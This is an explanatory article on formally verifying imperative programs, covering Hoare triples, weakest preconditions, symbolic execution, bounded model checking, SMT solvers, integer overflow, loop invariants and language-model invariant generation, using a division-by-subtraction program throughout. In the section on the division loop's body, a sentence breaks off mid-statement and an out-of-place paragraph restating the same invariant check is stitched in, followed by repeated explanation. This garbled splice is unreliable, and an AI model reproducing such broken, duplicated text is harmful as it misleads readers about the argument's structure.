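# Automated software verification by AI systems: what an AI must understand about imperative code

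## What it means to prove an imperative program correct

Formal software verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. The proof covers every possible run of the program, including those nobody has tried. Most working software is imperative, meaning that it consists of commands that change stored values in a set order. For decades human experts wrote the proofs about such programs, slowly, and mainly for software that justified the expense. AI systems built on large language models now write some of these proofs too. Like human provers, they have to work out which values the program stores, how each command changes them, why the loops give the right answer, and what the code is for.

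### State and order

A program's state at any moment of a run consists of the values of all its variables and of every memory cell in use. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) defines a state as a function from variables to the values they hold. An assignment such as x := x + 1 (read "x becomes x + 1") produces a new state that differs from the current one only in the value of x. The rest of a simple language is control flow, which determines whether the program next runs the following command, one of two branches, or another pass through a loop. A run is then a sequence of states. If nothing in the program is random or concurrent, its meaning is a rule that takes each starting state to one final state, or to none if the run never finishes.

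What makes such code hard to read is that a line has no fixed meaning by itself. Here is a three-line program from Software Foundations' *Hoare Logic, Part II*, a chapter of an online textbook, which swaps two numbers without a spare variable:

```
X := X + Y;
Y := X − Y;
X := X − Y
```

If the swap program starts with X = 5 and Y = 3, the first line adds Y to X, making X equal to 8. The second computes X − Y, which is 5, and stores it in Y. The third computes X − Y again and stores it in X, but the result is now 3 because Y has changed. If the last two lines were exchanged, the program would end with X = 5 and Y = 2 instead of swapping the values. Anyone who wants to know what the last line does must keep track of the effect of every line before it. In a large program, the line that matters may be in another file, written by someone else years earlier.

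A pure function's result depends only on its arguments, so the larger of 3 and 8 is 8 wherever the expression appears. Hughes (1984), in *Why Functional Programming Matters*, lists what follows when a whole program consists of such functions. Variables never change once they have a value, a call has no effect beyond its result, the order of execution doesn't matter, and a name and its value can replace each other, as in school algebra. Hughes thought this list made a poor case for functional languages, since it mostly describes what they lack, and saw their real benefit in better ways of combining small programs. The list matters a good deal for proof, though, because algebra applies directly to pure functions but applies to imperative code only after somebody has worked out which state each expression refers to.

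### Specifications and Hoare triples

Correctness is relative to a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A specification for imperative code usually consists of a precondition, which is what one assumes about the state before the code runs, and a postcondition, which is what must hold of the state afterwards.

Apt and Olderog trace the idea of attaching statements to points in a program to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing asked how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". Turing proposed that the programmer write down definite assertions, which a checker could confirm one at a time and from which the correctness of the whole would follow. His example was a routine that computed factorials using only addition. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) turned this idea into a formal method for flowcharts. One attaches a proposition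 to every arrow, then proves for each box that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out will be true too. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) extended the method to ordinary program text, with axioms and rules that follow how commands are combined.

In modern notation, a Hoare triple is written {P} C {Q}. It is true if, whenever the code C starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is true, but {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is false. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} are both true, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} is also true. A proof about a long program can therefore follow the program's structure, one part at a time.

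A triple constrains only the runs that finish. Floyd made the same reservation when he required control to leave a command, "if at all", by an exit whose proposition is true. Code that satisfies a triple in this sense is partially correct, meaning that it is right if it stops. Total correctness also requires it to stop from every starting state the precondition allows. For example, a loop that does nothing while r·r differs from a is a partially correct program for square roots, because r is a square root of a if the loop ends, but on nearly every input it runs forever.

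### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's paper illustrated its rules with a program that divides x by y using only subtraction and counting. With its first two commands exchanged, which makes no difference, it runs:

```
q := 0;
r := x;
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y;
    q := q + 1
```

All values are whole numbers. The precondition is x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is x = q·y + r with 0 ≤ r < y, so that q is the quotient and r the remainder. Calling the program DIV and writing ∧ for "and", the triple is

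{x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0} DIV {x = q·y + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < y}.

Without the condition r < y, a program that only set q to 0 and r to x would pass. Even the full postcondition is too weak, because its names refer to final values. A program that set x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 would satisfy it without dividing anything. A complete specification also requires x and y to keep their starting values, which DIV clearly does because no line assigns to them. Hoare called a very similar formula a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

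For x = 7 and y = 2 the run goes like this:

| Point in the run | q | r | r ≥ y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 7 | yes |
| After one pass | 1 | 5 | yes |
| After two passes | 2 | 3 | yes |
| After three passes | 3 | 1 | no, so the loop ends |

The result is q = 3 and r = 1, and 7 = 3·2 + 1. This run checks the program only for 7 and 2, and a million runs would still leave every other pair unchecked. There are infinitely many pairs, and even on a machine that limits x and y to 32 bits, testing all 2⁶⁴ of them at a billion runs a second would take about 585 years. A proof covers every pair at once by using a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop repeats.

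The condition y > 0 is needed for termination. If y = 0, the command r := r − y changes nothing, the test r ≥ y stays true, and q increases forever. Hoare assumed only that the numbers were nonnegative, which allows y = 0. His 1969 proof is still valid because it proves partial correctness, which only concerns runs that terminate, and he wrote that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. Software Foundations works through the same program, also without excluding a zero divisor, but remarks that the program will terminate once one puts in concrete numbers. That is false when the divisor is 0. The formal triple is still true, so the mistake shows how easily a reader can take a proved triple to guarantee more than it does. Apt and Olderog avoid the problem by assuming y > 0 from the start.

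Machine integers add a further complication because they have a maximum value. Hoare's proof uses nine axioms of arithmetic that hold for unlimited nonnegative integers and also for finite ones, under any of three treatments of overflow: the program never completes, the result stays at the largest number, or the count wraps round to zero. The proof therefore applies to all of these machines. A proof that relied on an axiom false of the actual hardware would establish nothing about how the program behaves on it.

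### Testing and fuzzing beside proof

Programmers mostly gain confidence in code by running it and checking what it does. The most common kind of test fixes one input and one expected output. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of a sort function that should return [2, 4, 5, 10] when given [2, 10, 5, 4]. It points out that such tests have a weakness, because a developer who did not think of an awkward case while testing probably did not think of it while writing the code either. Property-based testing checks a general property on many inputs instead of a single expected output. For DIV, the property could be the postcondition. Fuzzing runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs, usually just to find crashes.

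Fuzzing can run for years and still miss bugs. Google (2014) described fuzzing FFmpeg, a widely used C program for recording and converting audio and video, continuously for two years, first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. In July 2026, InfoQ reported a critical flaw in FFmpeg that could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through a crafted media file (*AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access*, 2026). The flaw was sixteen years old, so it was already present when Google began fuzzing.

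*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) explains why more machines do not solve the problem. A computer at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which, so every one had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness must argue from a mechanism's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. This is the reasoning behind the well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Size makes correctness harder to achieve. If each of N components is right with probability p, the whole is right with probability about pᴺ, so a program with a thousand components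 at 99% each has roughly one chance in 23,000 of being right.

The remark is slightly too strong, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Testing can establish correctness when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. One can also prove that a function that is right for one member of a class of inputs is right for the whole class, and then test a single member. The essay is more concerned with effort, and gives the example of a function that returns the element just before x in a list but fails when x comes first. A test catches this only if somebody thinks of the case, whereas Dafny, a tool that checks code against written specifications, catches it immediately. After the bug is fixed, however, Dafny raises a false alarm about a possible access to an empty list, which persists until the programmer adds a hint. The essay considers testing more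 robust because a handful of tests may already find a bug, while half a proof is of little use.

That is a fair argument about human labour, but it is weaker wherever a machine can supply the hints. The essay's other point holds even then, because a proof only shows that code meets its specification, and code that does so can still have bugs. DIV also illustrates an advantage of testing, since anyone who ran Hoare's version with y = 0 would discover within seconds that it hangs, which the 1969 proof does not rule out.

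### Two kinds of tool

Floyd expected machines to do much of the verification. The programmer would attach propositions to the entrances of a flowchart and to one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the remaining propositions and try to prove the result. Annotation-based verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and Why3 work much like this. The programmer writes specifications and loop invariants into the code. The tool derives verification conditions, logical formulas whose truth implies that the code meets its specification, and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many kinds of logical and arithmetical formula. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives the division program in Why3. It adds little to the bare code: a "requires" clause for the precondition, an "ensures" clause for the postcondition, an invariant, and a "variant", a quantity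 that shrinks on every pass and so guarantees that the loop ends. Filliâtre also includes Hoare's own version, marked "diverges" because nothing in it rules out running forever.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the user writes the proof step by step, with automation for the routine parts. A small component called the kernel, or proof checker, accepts or rejects the finished proof. Software Foundations uses Rocq this way and proves Hoare's rules as theorems about a small programming language. This approach takes more work but can prove more. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Galois mentions that people have used such tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but adds that even experts find the proofs slow to write and easy to get wrong.

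With either kind of tool, finding a proof is hard, but checking a complete one is mechanical because each step either fits a rule or does not. Software Foundations observes that one can find a program's assertions almost mechanically, except for loop invariants, which somebody has to think of. Mechanical checking makes proof a good match for AI systems. A language model can, without doing harm, guess, make mistakes and produce arguments that nobody can follow, as long as the checker accepts only valid proofs.

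To give an idea of the scale with an example from mathematics, in August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which took 11 days and, by Anthropic's count, 13 million lines. Hardly anyone will ever read them, and nobody needs to in order to know that the theorem follows. Anthropic (2026) reports that the proof rests on three standard axioms and that two independent external checkers were used alongside Lean. Such a guarantee is only as good as the checker, and checkers have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates this with a bogus proof that Lean accepted. Checkers also cannot determine whether the specification was the right one.

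### What no algorithm can do

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. It follows that no verifier can decide, for every Hoare triple, whether the triple is true. For any program A with its input fixed, consider the triple {true} A {false}. No state satisfies "false", so under partial correctness the triple is true exactly when A never halts. A verifier that could decide every such triple would therefore solve the halting problem. The same is true of total correctness, since {true} A {true} is totally correct exactly when A halts. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1951 by proving that no algorithm can decide any property of what programs compute, unless every program has the property or none does.

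Verification is still possible even though no single method gives the right answer for every program. A tool can work within this limit by returning "proved", "refuted" or "unknown", and the practical question is how often it has to return "unknown". Floyd held that one can prove termination for most correct programs, although he mentioned a kind for which the difficulty is intrinsic, a mechanical search for proofs that cannot always determine when to give up. His optimism is reasonable because programmers seldom write a loop without some idea of why it will end with the right answer, and that idea is usually the core of a proof.

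Hoare's rules alone cannot prove every true triple, because some proofs depend on facts of arithmetic. Proving {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}, for example, requires the fact that 0 ≠ 1, and no proof system captures all the truths of arithmetic. Apt and Olderog recount how Stephen Cook separated this limit of arithmetic from the strength of the rules themselves. If every true statement of arithmetic may be assumed, and the assertion language can describe the states a program can reach, Hoare's rules suffice to prove every true partial-correctness triple about programs built from assignments, sequences and while loops. The difficulty then lies entirely in finding strong enough assertions, especially loop invariants, and proving the arithmetic that connects them.

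## How code is turned into logical formulas

A Hoare triple mixes code with logic, so a verifier must turn it into a formula containing no code before a solver can use it. The usual method starts from the required result and works backwards through the program, calculating at each command what must already be true for the rest to succeed.

### Weakest preconditions

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) introduced the weakest precondition, written wp(S, R). It is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which the code S is certain to finish in a state satisfying R. "Weakest" means that it excludes no starting state that would work. A program S with precondition P and postcondition R is totally correct exactly when P implies wp(S, R).

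For an assignment, the calculation is a substitution:

wp(x := E, R) = R with E written in place of every x.

To find what guarantees x = 5 after x := x + 1, one replaces x with x + 1 in "x = 5". The result is x + 1 = 5, or x = 4. This works because "x = 5" describes the new value of x, which equals the value of x + 1 before the assignment. The rule assumes that no other name refers to the same memory cell as x, which pointers can make false.

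For a sequence, one treats the last command first:

wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)).

For the three-line swap program, suppose the result should be X = b ∧ Y = a. Working backward through the last line, X := X − Y, gives X − Y = b ∧ Y = a. Working backward through Y := X − Y gives X − (X − Y) = b ∧ X − Y = a, which simplifies to Y = b ∧ X − Y = a. Working backward through X := X + Y leaves X = a ∧ Y = b as the condition on the starting values. This proves, without tracing a run, that the program swaps any two numbers.

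For a conditional, each branch must work whenever the program takes it. With ⇒ for "implies" and ¬ for "not", the rule is

wp(if B then S₁ else S₂, R) = (B ⇒ wp(S₁, R)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(S₂, R)).

Dijkstra used such calculations to find programs as well as to check them. For a program that sets m to the larger of x and y, the required result is (m = x or m = y) ∧ m ≥ x ∧ m ≥ y. To try the assignment m := x, we substitute x for m and get (x = x or x = y) ∧ x ≥ x ∧ x ≥ y, which reduces to x ≥ y. The assignment is correct exactly when x ≥ y, so this is the condition the program must test before making it.

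### The body of the division loop

Each pass through the loop of DIV, the division program, runs r := r − y and then q := q + 1. The required result of a pass is the loop's invariant, x = q·y + r ∧ r ≥ 0, which the rules above do not produce. The table starts at the end of the loop body and works upwards.

| Point in the body | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| Before r := r − y | x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) ∧ r − y ≥ 0 |
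| Before q := q + 1 | x = (q + 1)·y + r ∧ r ≥ 0 |
| At the end of the pass | x = q·y + r ∧ r ≥ 0 |

A pass only begins when the loop test r ≥ y is true, and the invariant is true then too. The verification condition for the body is therefore

A verifier can turn code into a logical formula by working out what must be true before a statement runs for a given property to hold afterward. For example, a loop can divide x by y through repeated subtraction, running `r := r − y; q := q + 1` while r ≥ y. Its invariant, the property that should hold before and after each iteration, is x = q·y + r ∧ r ≥ 0. To check that the loop body preserves the invariant, the verifier replaces q with q + 1 and r with r − y in the invariant, then tries to prove that the original invariant and the loop condition together imply the result: (x = q·y + r ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ r ≥ y) ⇒ (x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) ∧ r − y ≥ 0). This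 formula is valid over the integers because (q + 1)·y + (r − y) simplifies to q·y + r, and r ≥ y implies r − y ≥ 0.

The rest is school algebra. The expression (q + 1)·y + (r − y) simplifies to q·y + r, and r − y ≥ 0 is equivalent to r ≥ y. One of the two lemmas in Hoare's 1969 proof is almost the same fact. The formula is true even for y = 0, because it covers a single pass through the loop, not whether the loop ends.

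A mistake in the code would make the formula false. If the body added 2 to q instead of 1, the formula would require x = (q + 2)·y + (r − y), which simplifies to x = q·y + r + y. This matches the assumption only when y = 0.

### Running the program on symbols

Symbolic execution goes forwards instead. A tool runs the program with symbols in place of the inputs, and Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe what it keeps for each path: the next command, a store that gives every variable's value as an expression in those symbols, and a path constraint, which collects the conditions under which a run goes that way. An assignment updates the store. A branch splits the path in two, one with the test added to its constraint and the other with the test's negation. Their example amounts to this:

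```
x := 1; y := 0;
if a ≠ 0 then
    y := x + 3;
    if b = 0 then x := 2·(a + b);
assert x ≠ y
```

The program has three paths. If a = 0, x is 1 and y is 0, so the assertion holds. If neither input is 0, x is 1 and y is 4, so the assertion holds again. If a ≠ 0 and b = 0, x is 2·(a + b) and y is 4, so the assertion fails when 2·(a + b) = 4. A solver finds a = 2 and b = 0, a pair that random testing would be very unlikely to try.

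The number of paths grows quickly, though. Thirty independent branches in sequence give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and a loop can give infinitely many. DIV has one path for every possible quotient, because its loop makes exactly k passes when k·y ≤ x < (k + 1)·y. Baldoni and colleagues consider exhaustive symbolic execution unlikely to scale beyond small applications, so most tools explore only part of the tree and may miss errors.

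One common compromise is to run the program on concrete values, such as a = 1 and b = 1, and record the constraints along its path. The tool then negates one of them, here b ≠ 0, and uses a solver to find an input that should take the other branch, such as a = 1 and b = 0. The new input can take a different path than predicted when the program calls code that the tool does not track. Baldoni and colleagues cite one system in which over 60% of such inputs did so. The method has still been very effective at finding bugs. During the development of Windows 7, it found nearly 30% of all the bugs discovered by file fuzzing, after other analyses had missed them.

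### Unrolling loops a fixed number of times

Bounded model checking encodes all paths up to a limited length in one formula. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) explains that CPAchecker copies each loop body up to n times, encodes every path and every possible violation within that limit, and gives the formula to a solver. If some values satisfy the formula, they describe a run that breaks the specification, and the verdict is FALSE. If none do, the program is safe up to the bound, and the verdict is TRUE if n passes are enough to finish every loop and UNKNOWN if they are not.

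With a bound of 3, such a tool can confirm DIV for every input pair whose quotient is at most 3. If the precondition limited x to 7 or less, a bound of 7 would be enough to confirm it for every allowed input. For full signed 32-bit inputs, the loop can run 2,147,483,647 times when y = 1, which is too many iterations to unroll.

The method works much better on some loops. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by halving the range at each pass, so it needs few passes. *CBMC* (2023), which describes a bounded model checker for C, gives an example where six unrollings are enough. The checker can confirm this by adding an assertion that no run needs another pass, and the assertion fails with any smaller bound. When a loop has no upper limit on its number of passes, the tool is useful only for finding bugs. According to *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving*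 (2018), the bound makes the problem decidable but also limits the method. A proof with an invariant is not restricted to a fixed number of passes.

### What the solver does

All these methods end by querying an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, where a theory is a body of facts about, say, integers or arrays. To prove a verification condition, the tool checks with the solver whether the condition's negation can be satisfied. If no values satisfy the negation, the condition is always true. Any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample. For the faulty loop body that adds 2 to q, a solver could return x = 7, y = 2, q = 0 and r = 7. One pass then leaves q = 2 and r = 5, so q·y + r is 9 when it should equal x, which is 7.

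The solver's search procedure assigns true or false to each comparison, looking for a combination that makes the whole formula true. A specialised procedure then checks whether the comparisons can all have those values at once. If they cannot, the solver rules out that combination and tries another. For the correct loop body, a violation would need either r − y < 0, which contradicts r ≥ y, or a failure of the equation, which contradicts the algebra. The solver therefore rules out every combination, which proves the condition.

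Solvers are fast and reliable when unknowns are only added, compared or multiplied by constants. Products of two unknowns are much harder. In DIV the solver can treat q·y as a single unknown, but in general no algorithm can decide whether an equation built from such products has a whole-number solution. With 32-bit values the possibilities are finite, so the question is decidable in principle, but the search may take impractically long. Statements about every element of an array are hard for a different reason, because the solver has to choose which elements to consider and may return "unknown". *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still names constraint solving as the main bottleneck on large programs.

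Users often cannot tell whether a solver is about to finish. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes how easily a user of F*, a language whose verifier relies on an SMT solver, can write something that keeps the solver running for hours. Experienced users develop a sense of what the solver will accept and shape their code around it, which Langley compares to serving "a complex and fickle god". According to slides from the Lean project (Lean, 2026), the solver Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but its proofs of whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. Z3's creator, Leonardo de Moura, started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that a person guides. A timeout leaves the claim unproved, which does less damage than a correct proof of a formula about the wrong arithmetic.

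### Which arithmetic?

Binary search has to find the middle of a range, and the obvious command is mid := (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. The condition to prove is

0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ⇒ lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi.

This is true for ordinary whole numbers, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If lo and hi are both 1.5 billion, their sum of 3 billion is too large. A machine that wraps around on overflow stores the sum as 3,000,000,000 − 2³² = −1,294,967,296, and half of that is −647,483,648. The search then looks for an element at a negative position.

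Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recounts that Jon Bentley proved and tested a binary search in the book *Programming Pearls* whose midpoint calculation could overflow, and that the error went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version had the same error and was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The error appears only in arrays of about a billion elements or more. Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one must also test it. That seems the wrong lesson here, since Bentley did test the program, and no test at the time could have used an array that large. The proof needed to account for integer overflow. SBV, a library that checks programs with SMT solvers, includes the same midpoint calculation among its examples and reports the 32-bit overflow automatically.

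Hoare foresaw this kind of problem in 1969. A proof from machine-independent axioms will fail wherever the program depends on the machine, and the programmer must then either change the program or state the extra assumption as a precondition. Hoare's nine axioms also hold on machines whose integer arithmetic wraps around on overflow, so nobody could have derived the midpoint formula from them alone.

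Writing lo + (hi − lo)/2 repairs the command, because no intermediate result exceeds hi. The example from symbolic execution can overflow too, as the original midpoint could. Over ordinary integers, its assertion fails only for a = 2 and b = 0, but if 32-bit arithmetic wraps around, it also fails for a = −2,147,483,646 and b = 0, because doubling that value of a gives 4.

### Undefined behaviour

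In Java, integer overflow always wraps round, so a verifier can predict the result even when it is wrong. In C, signed overflow is undefined behaviour: the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. Compilers use this freedom to make code faster. Suppose a programmer checks for overflow after the addition by testing whether lo + hi < 0. If the compiler can establish that lo and hi are never negative, it may delete the test, because only an overflow could make the sum negative. The program can then pass its tests when compiled without optimisation but fail in the optimised version that people use. Reading outside an array and dividing an integer by zero are also undefined in C.

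A verifier for C therefore has to generate an additional verification condition for each signed addition, stating that the result fits in its type, rather than choose a rule for overflow. It must reject the program if it cannot prove one of these conditions. Bloch's first repair for C added lo and hi as signed numbers and converted the sum to unsigned only afterwards, too late to prevent the undefined overflow. *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) pointed out the error within four days, and Bloch corrected the line in 2008. The corrected version converts both numbers to unsigned before adding them, and C defines unsigned arithmetic to wrap around at 2³².

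A model of a programming language has to get other details right besides overflow. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents running Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 translate C functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, with C's wrap-around unsigned arithmetic made explicit. The agents tested each translation against real Python on at least 50,000 inputs before proving anything about it. Some valid proofs were still wrong about Python, for instance because requests for memory always succeeded in one translation.

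### Source, intermediate form or machine code

A compiler translates source code through one or more intermediate forms into the instructions that a processor runs. A verifier can model the program at any of these levels.

| Level | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Names, types and loops are visible, so formulas are short and proofs easier to write | The model must cover the whole language, including undefined behaviour, and the compiler may introduce errors afterwards |
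| Compiler's intermediate form | Fewer kinds of command, and one model can serve several languages | Some source structure is gone, and the later stages of compilation still need trust |
| Machine instructions | The proof concerns the code that actually runs, whatever language or compiler produced it | Variables become registers and addresses, loops become jumps, and each new build may need a new proof |

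The intermediate level is a popular compromise. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about part of Binder, a Linux driver that passes messages between programs. The tools Charon and Aeneas translate the Rust code into Lean. The proof shows that the decoding code returns either a valid object or an error for any bytes a user program supplies, and never panics, which is Rust's term for an abrupt stop. The proof relies on one unproved axiom about the sizes of data types. Working on compiled code also raises a problem with specifications written in the source language, because the compiler translates them too. Leino and Barnett's *To Goto Where No Statement Has Gone Before* (2010) solved part of this problem by turning the jumps of a compiled expression back into a formula whose size grows only in proportion to the code.

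At machine level, overflow has a definite result because the add instruction wraps around, and no compiler can later optimize on the assumption that overflow never happens. But the instruction set can be enormous. *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64* (Dasgupta, Park and colleagues, 2019) modelled 3,155 instruction variants for the processor family used in most PCs and servers, and testing the model exposed errors in the reference manual. Proofs also get longer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) needed about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof for security properties of the Signal messenger's compiled library, although people have to trust only the specifications and machine model, which are about 26,000 lines. This is worthwhile if AI agents write the proofs, but a human could not realistically write that much.

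### A complete x86 program

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about an entire Linux process rather than a single function. The proof, by the security company Zellic and its partner V12, covers everything from the system call that starts the process to the one that ends it. This includes memory allocation, input and output, and the start-up code of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind for an x86 program built with glibc. Zellic and V12 began the project in mid-September 2026 and released the proof on 30 October, using frontier AI models under expert guidance.

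Much of the difficulty lies in code the programmer never wrote. Before its main function begins, a plain C program built with glibc for x86 executes roughly ten times as many distinct instructions as one built with musl, a smaller C library, for the simpler RISC-V processor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports earlier proofs by Anthropic and the company Theorem that used RISC-V and musl. Compiled from musl for RISC-V, the string-comparison function strcmp has 14 instructions, with four branches and one return. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's machine is hand-optimised assembly that compares many bytes at once, with 316 instructions, 45 jumps and 12 returns. Because glibc calls strcmp during start-up, verifying even a trivial program requires a proof about all of that code.

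The theorem covers every run, but only under specific conditions. The program must have a single thread and contain its own copy of the library. Leip also assumes that the kernel never refuses a request for memory, that nothing outside interferes with the process, and that the system leaves glibc's optional settings alone. Every run that reaches main must end in the specified way. A run may crash or get stuck during start-up, although the theorem restricts what it can output in that case. A program that always crashed before main would satisfy that part of the claim, so an ordinary test run is still useful for showing that this program reaches main. The narrowest assumption is that the processor matches the one in Zellic's development machine. On a different processor, glibc might select another strcmp, and the proof would not apply.

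## Loop invariants and proofs of termination

A loop may make any number of passes, so a verifier cannot work backward from a loop's postcondition to its precondition with a fixed number of substitutions. It uses a loop invariant instead, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. By induction, the invariant is still true when the loop ends, however many passes it makes.

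### The three obligations

Suppose P is true just before the loop "while B do S" and Q must be true after it. To prove Q, an invariant I must meet three obligations: P must imply I, each run of S that starts with I and B true must leave I true, and I must imply Q when B is false.

| Obligation | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | P ⇒ I | I is true when the loop starts |
| Preservation | {I ∧ B} S {I} | If I is true when a pass begins, it is true when the pass ends |
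| Exit | (I ∧ ¬B) ⇒ Q | Once the loop test fails, I is strong enough to give the result |

For DIV, the invariant I is x = q·y + r ∧ r ≥ 0. To check establishment, working backwards through the two assignments before the loop, r := x and q := 0, turns I into x = 0·y + x ∧ x ≥ 0. The equation is always true, and x ≥ 0 follows from the precondition. Preservation is the formula about the loop body, already proved by school algebra. The exit obligation holds because the loop ends when r < y, which together with I gives the postcondition, x = q·y + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < y. DIV is therefore partially correct.

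This invariant is easy to find because it is the postcondition without r < y, which holds once the loop test fails. Another common way to find an invariant is to replace a constant in the postcondition with a variable. For example, a loop that adds up n numbers should end with s equal to the sum of all n, and its invariant is that s equals the sum of the first i. Many loops, however, need an invariant that includes a fact not found in the specification.

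### Two candidates that fail

The loop invariant r ≥ 0 is too weak on its own to prove DIV correct. It is true at the start and every pass preserves it, but the exit obligation fails. The state x = 7, y = 2, q = 0, r = 0 satisfies both r ≥ 0 and r < y, yet q·y + r is 0 rather than 7.

The candidate q·y ≤ x is also true throughout every run of DIV, since q never exceeds the quotient, but preservation fails. In the state x = 7, y = 2, q = 3, r = 5, the candidate holds because 6 ≤ 7, and the loop runs again because r ≥ y. That pass raises q to 4, which makes the candidate false because 8 > 7. DIV never reaches this state, but a proof of preservation can assume only the candidate and the loop test, and both hold there.

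An invariant is inductive if it satisfies establishment and preservation. The candidate q·y ≤ x is true after every pass but is not inductive, so a verifier will reject it. Adding x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0 makes it inductive. A stronger statement can be easier to prove than a weaker one because the proof for each pass starts from a stronger assumption.

### Ranking functions

The proof so far does not show that DIV terminates. To prove that it does, we look for a ranking function, which Why3 calls a variant. This is a quantity computed from the state that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. In DIV, we can use r. We first add y > 0 to the invariant, and this condition stays true because no line assigns to y. When a pass begins, r is at least 0, and the pass replaces it with r − y, which is smaller by at least 1. Since r is a whole number that starts at x and never drops below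 0, the loop makes at most x passes. If y could be 0, the obligation r − y < r would become r < r, which is false. A verifier that requires a ranking function therefore exposes the gap that Hoare's 1969 proof left open.

A termination proof needs a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall for ever. A lower limit alone is not enough, since a positive fraction that halves on every pass keeps falling but never gets below 0. Whole numbers with a lower limit are safe, and so are pairs of them in dictionary order, which compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose each pass either lowers b by 1, or lowers a by 1 and sets b to any whole number from 0 upwards. The value of b can rise, but the pair (a, b) always falls. As long as neither number can drop below 0, the loop must stop, although nobody can say in advance how many passes it will take.

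A proof that a loop runs forever also needs an invariant, which must imply the loop test. For DIV with a zero divisor, the invariant is y = 0 ∧ r ≥ 0. It is true at the start, every iteration preserves it, and it implies the loop test r ≥ y, so the loop can never exit.

### The search before language models

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on descriptions of sets of values and widens the descriptions until another pass adds nothing. With descriptions that record only a range for each variable, the analysis of DIV finds q ≥ 0. With linear inequalities between variables, it can also find r ≥ 0. Neither kind of description can express x = q·y + r, which multiplies two variables. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) write in *Loop Invariant Generation* that abstract interpretation in general struggles with non-linear patterns and remainders,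 and that an expert has to choose the kind of description.

Counterexample-guided search starts from a model of the program that keeps only a few facts about the state. The tool looks for a run of the model that breaks the specification. If the real program can make the same run, the tool has found a bug. Otherwise it works out which missing fact makes the run impossible, adds that fact to the model and searches again. The search may never end, because the tool can rule out failures after one pass through a loop, then two, then three, without finding an invariant that rules them out after any number of passes.

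Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published the Houdini algorithm in 2001. It starts with a pool of guessed invariants, drops any that are false when the loop starts, and assumes that all the rest are true when a pass begins. It then deletes every guess that the pass can make false and repeats the check on the smaller pool until nothing fails. For DIV, the pool might contain r = x, r ≥ 0, q·y ≤ x and x = q·y + r. Houdini deletes r = x, since r falls on every pass. It keeps the other three, including q·y ≤ x, which would have failed if checked alone. If the solver answers every query, Houdini ends with the largest set of guesses from the pool that can be proved together. But it never adds guesses, so the pool has to contain the right ones already.

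### Guess and check

Language models can generate many candidate invariants. In the method researchers call guess and check, a model proposes an invariant, and a sound tool checks whether it meets the three obligations and returns any failure to the model as feedback.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun et al., 2025) describes two early systems of this kind. Loopy (2023) passed the model's guessed invariants through a version of Houdini and asked the model to repair those that failed. Lemur (2024) treated a proposed invariant as a new goal, sometimes asked the model for a further invariant to help prove it, and backtracked when an attempt failed. On Code2Inv, a standard set of 133 small C programs with one loop each, Lemur solved 103 with GPT-3.5 and 107 with GPT-4.

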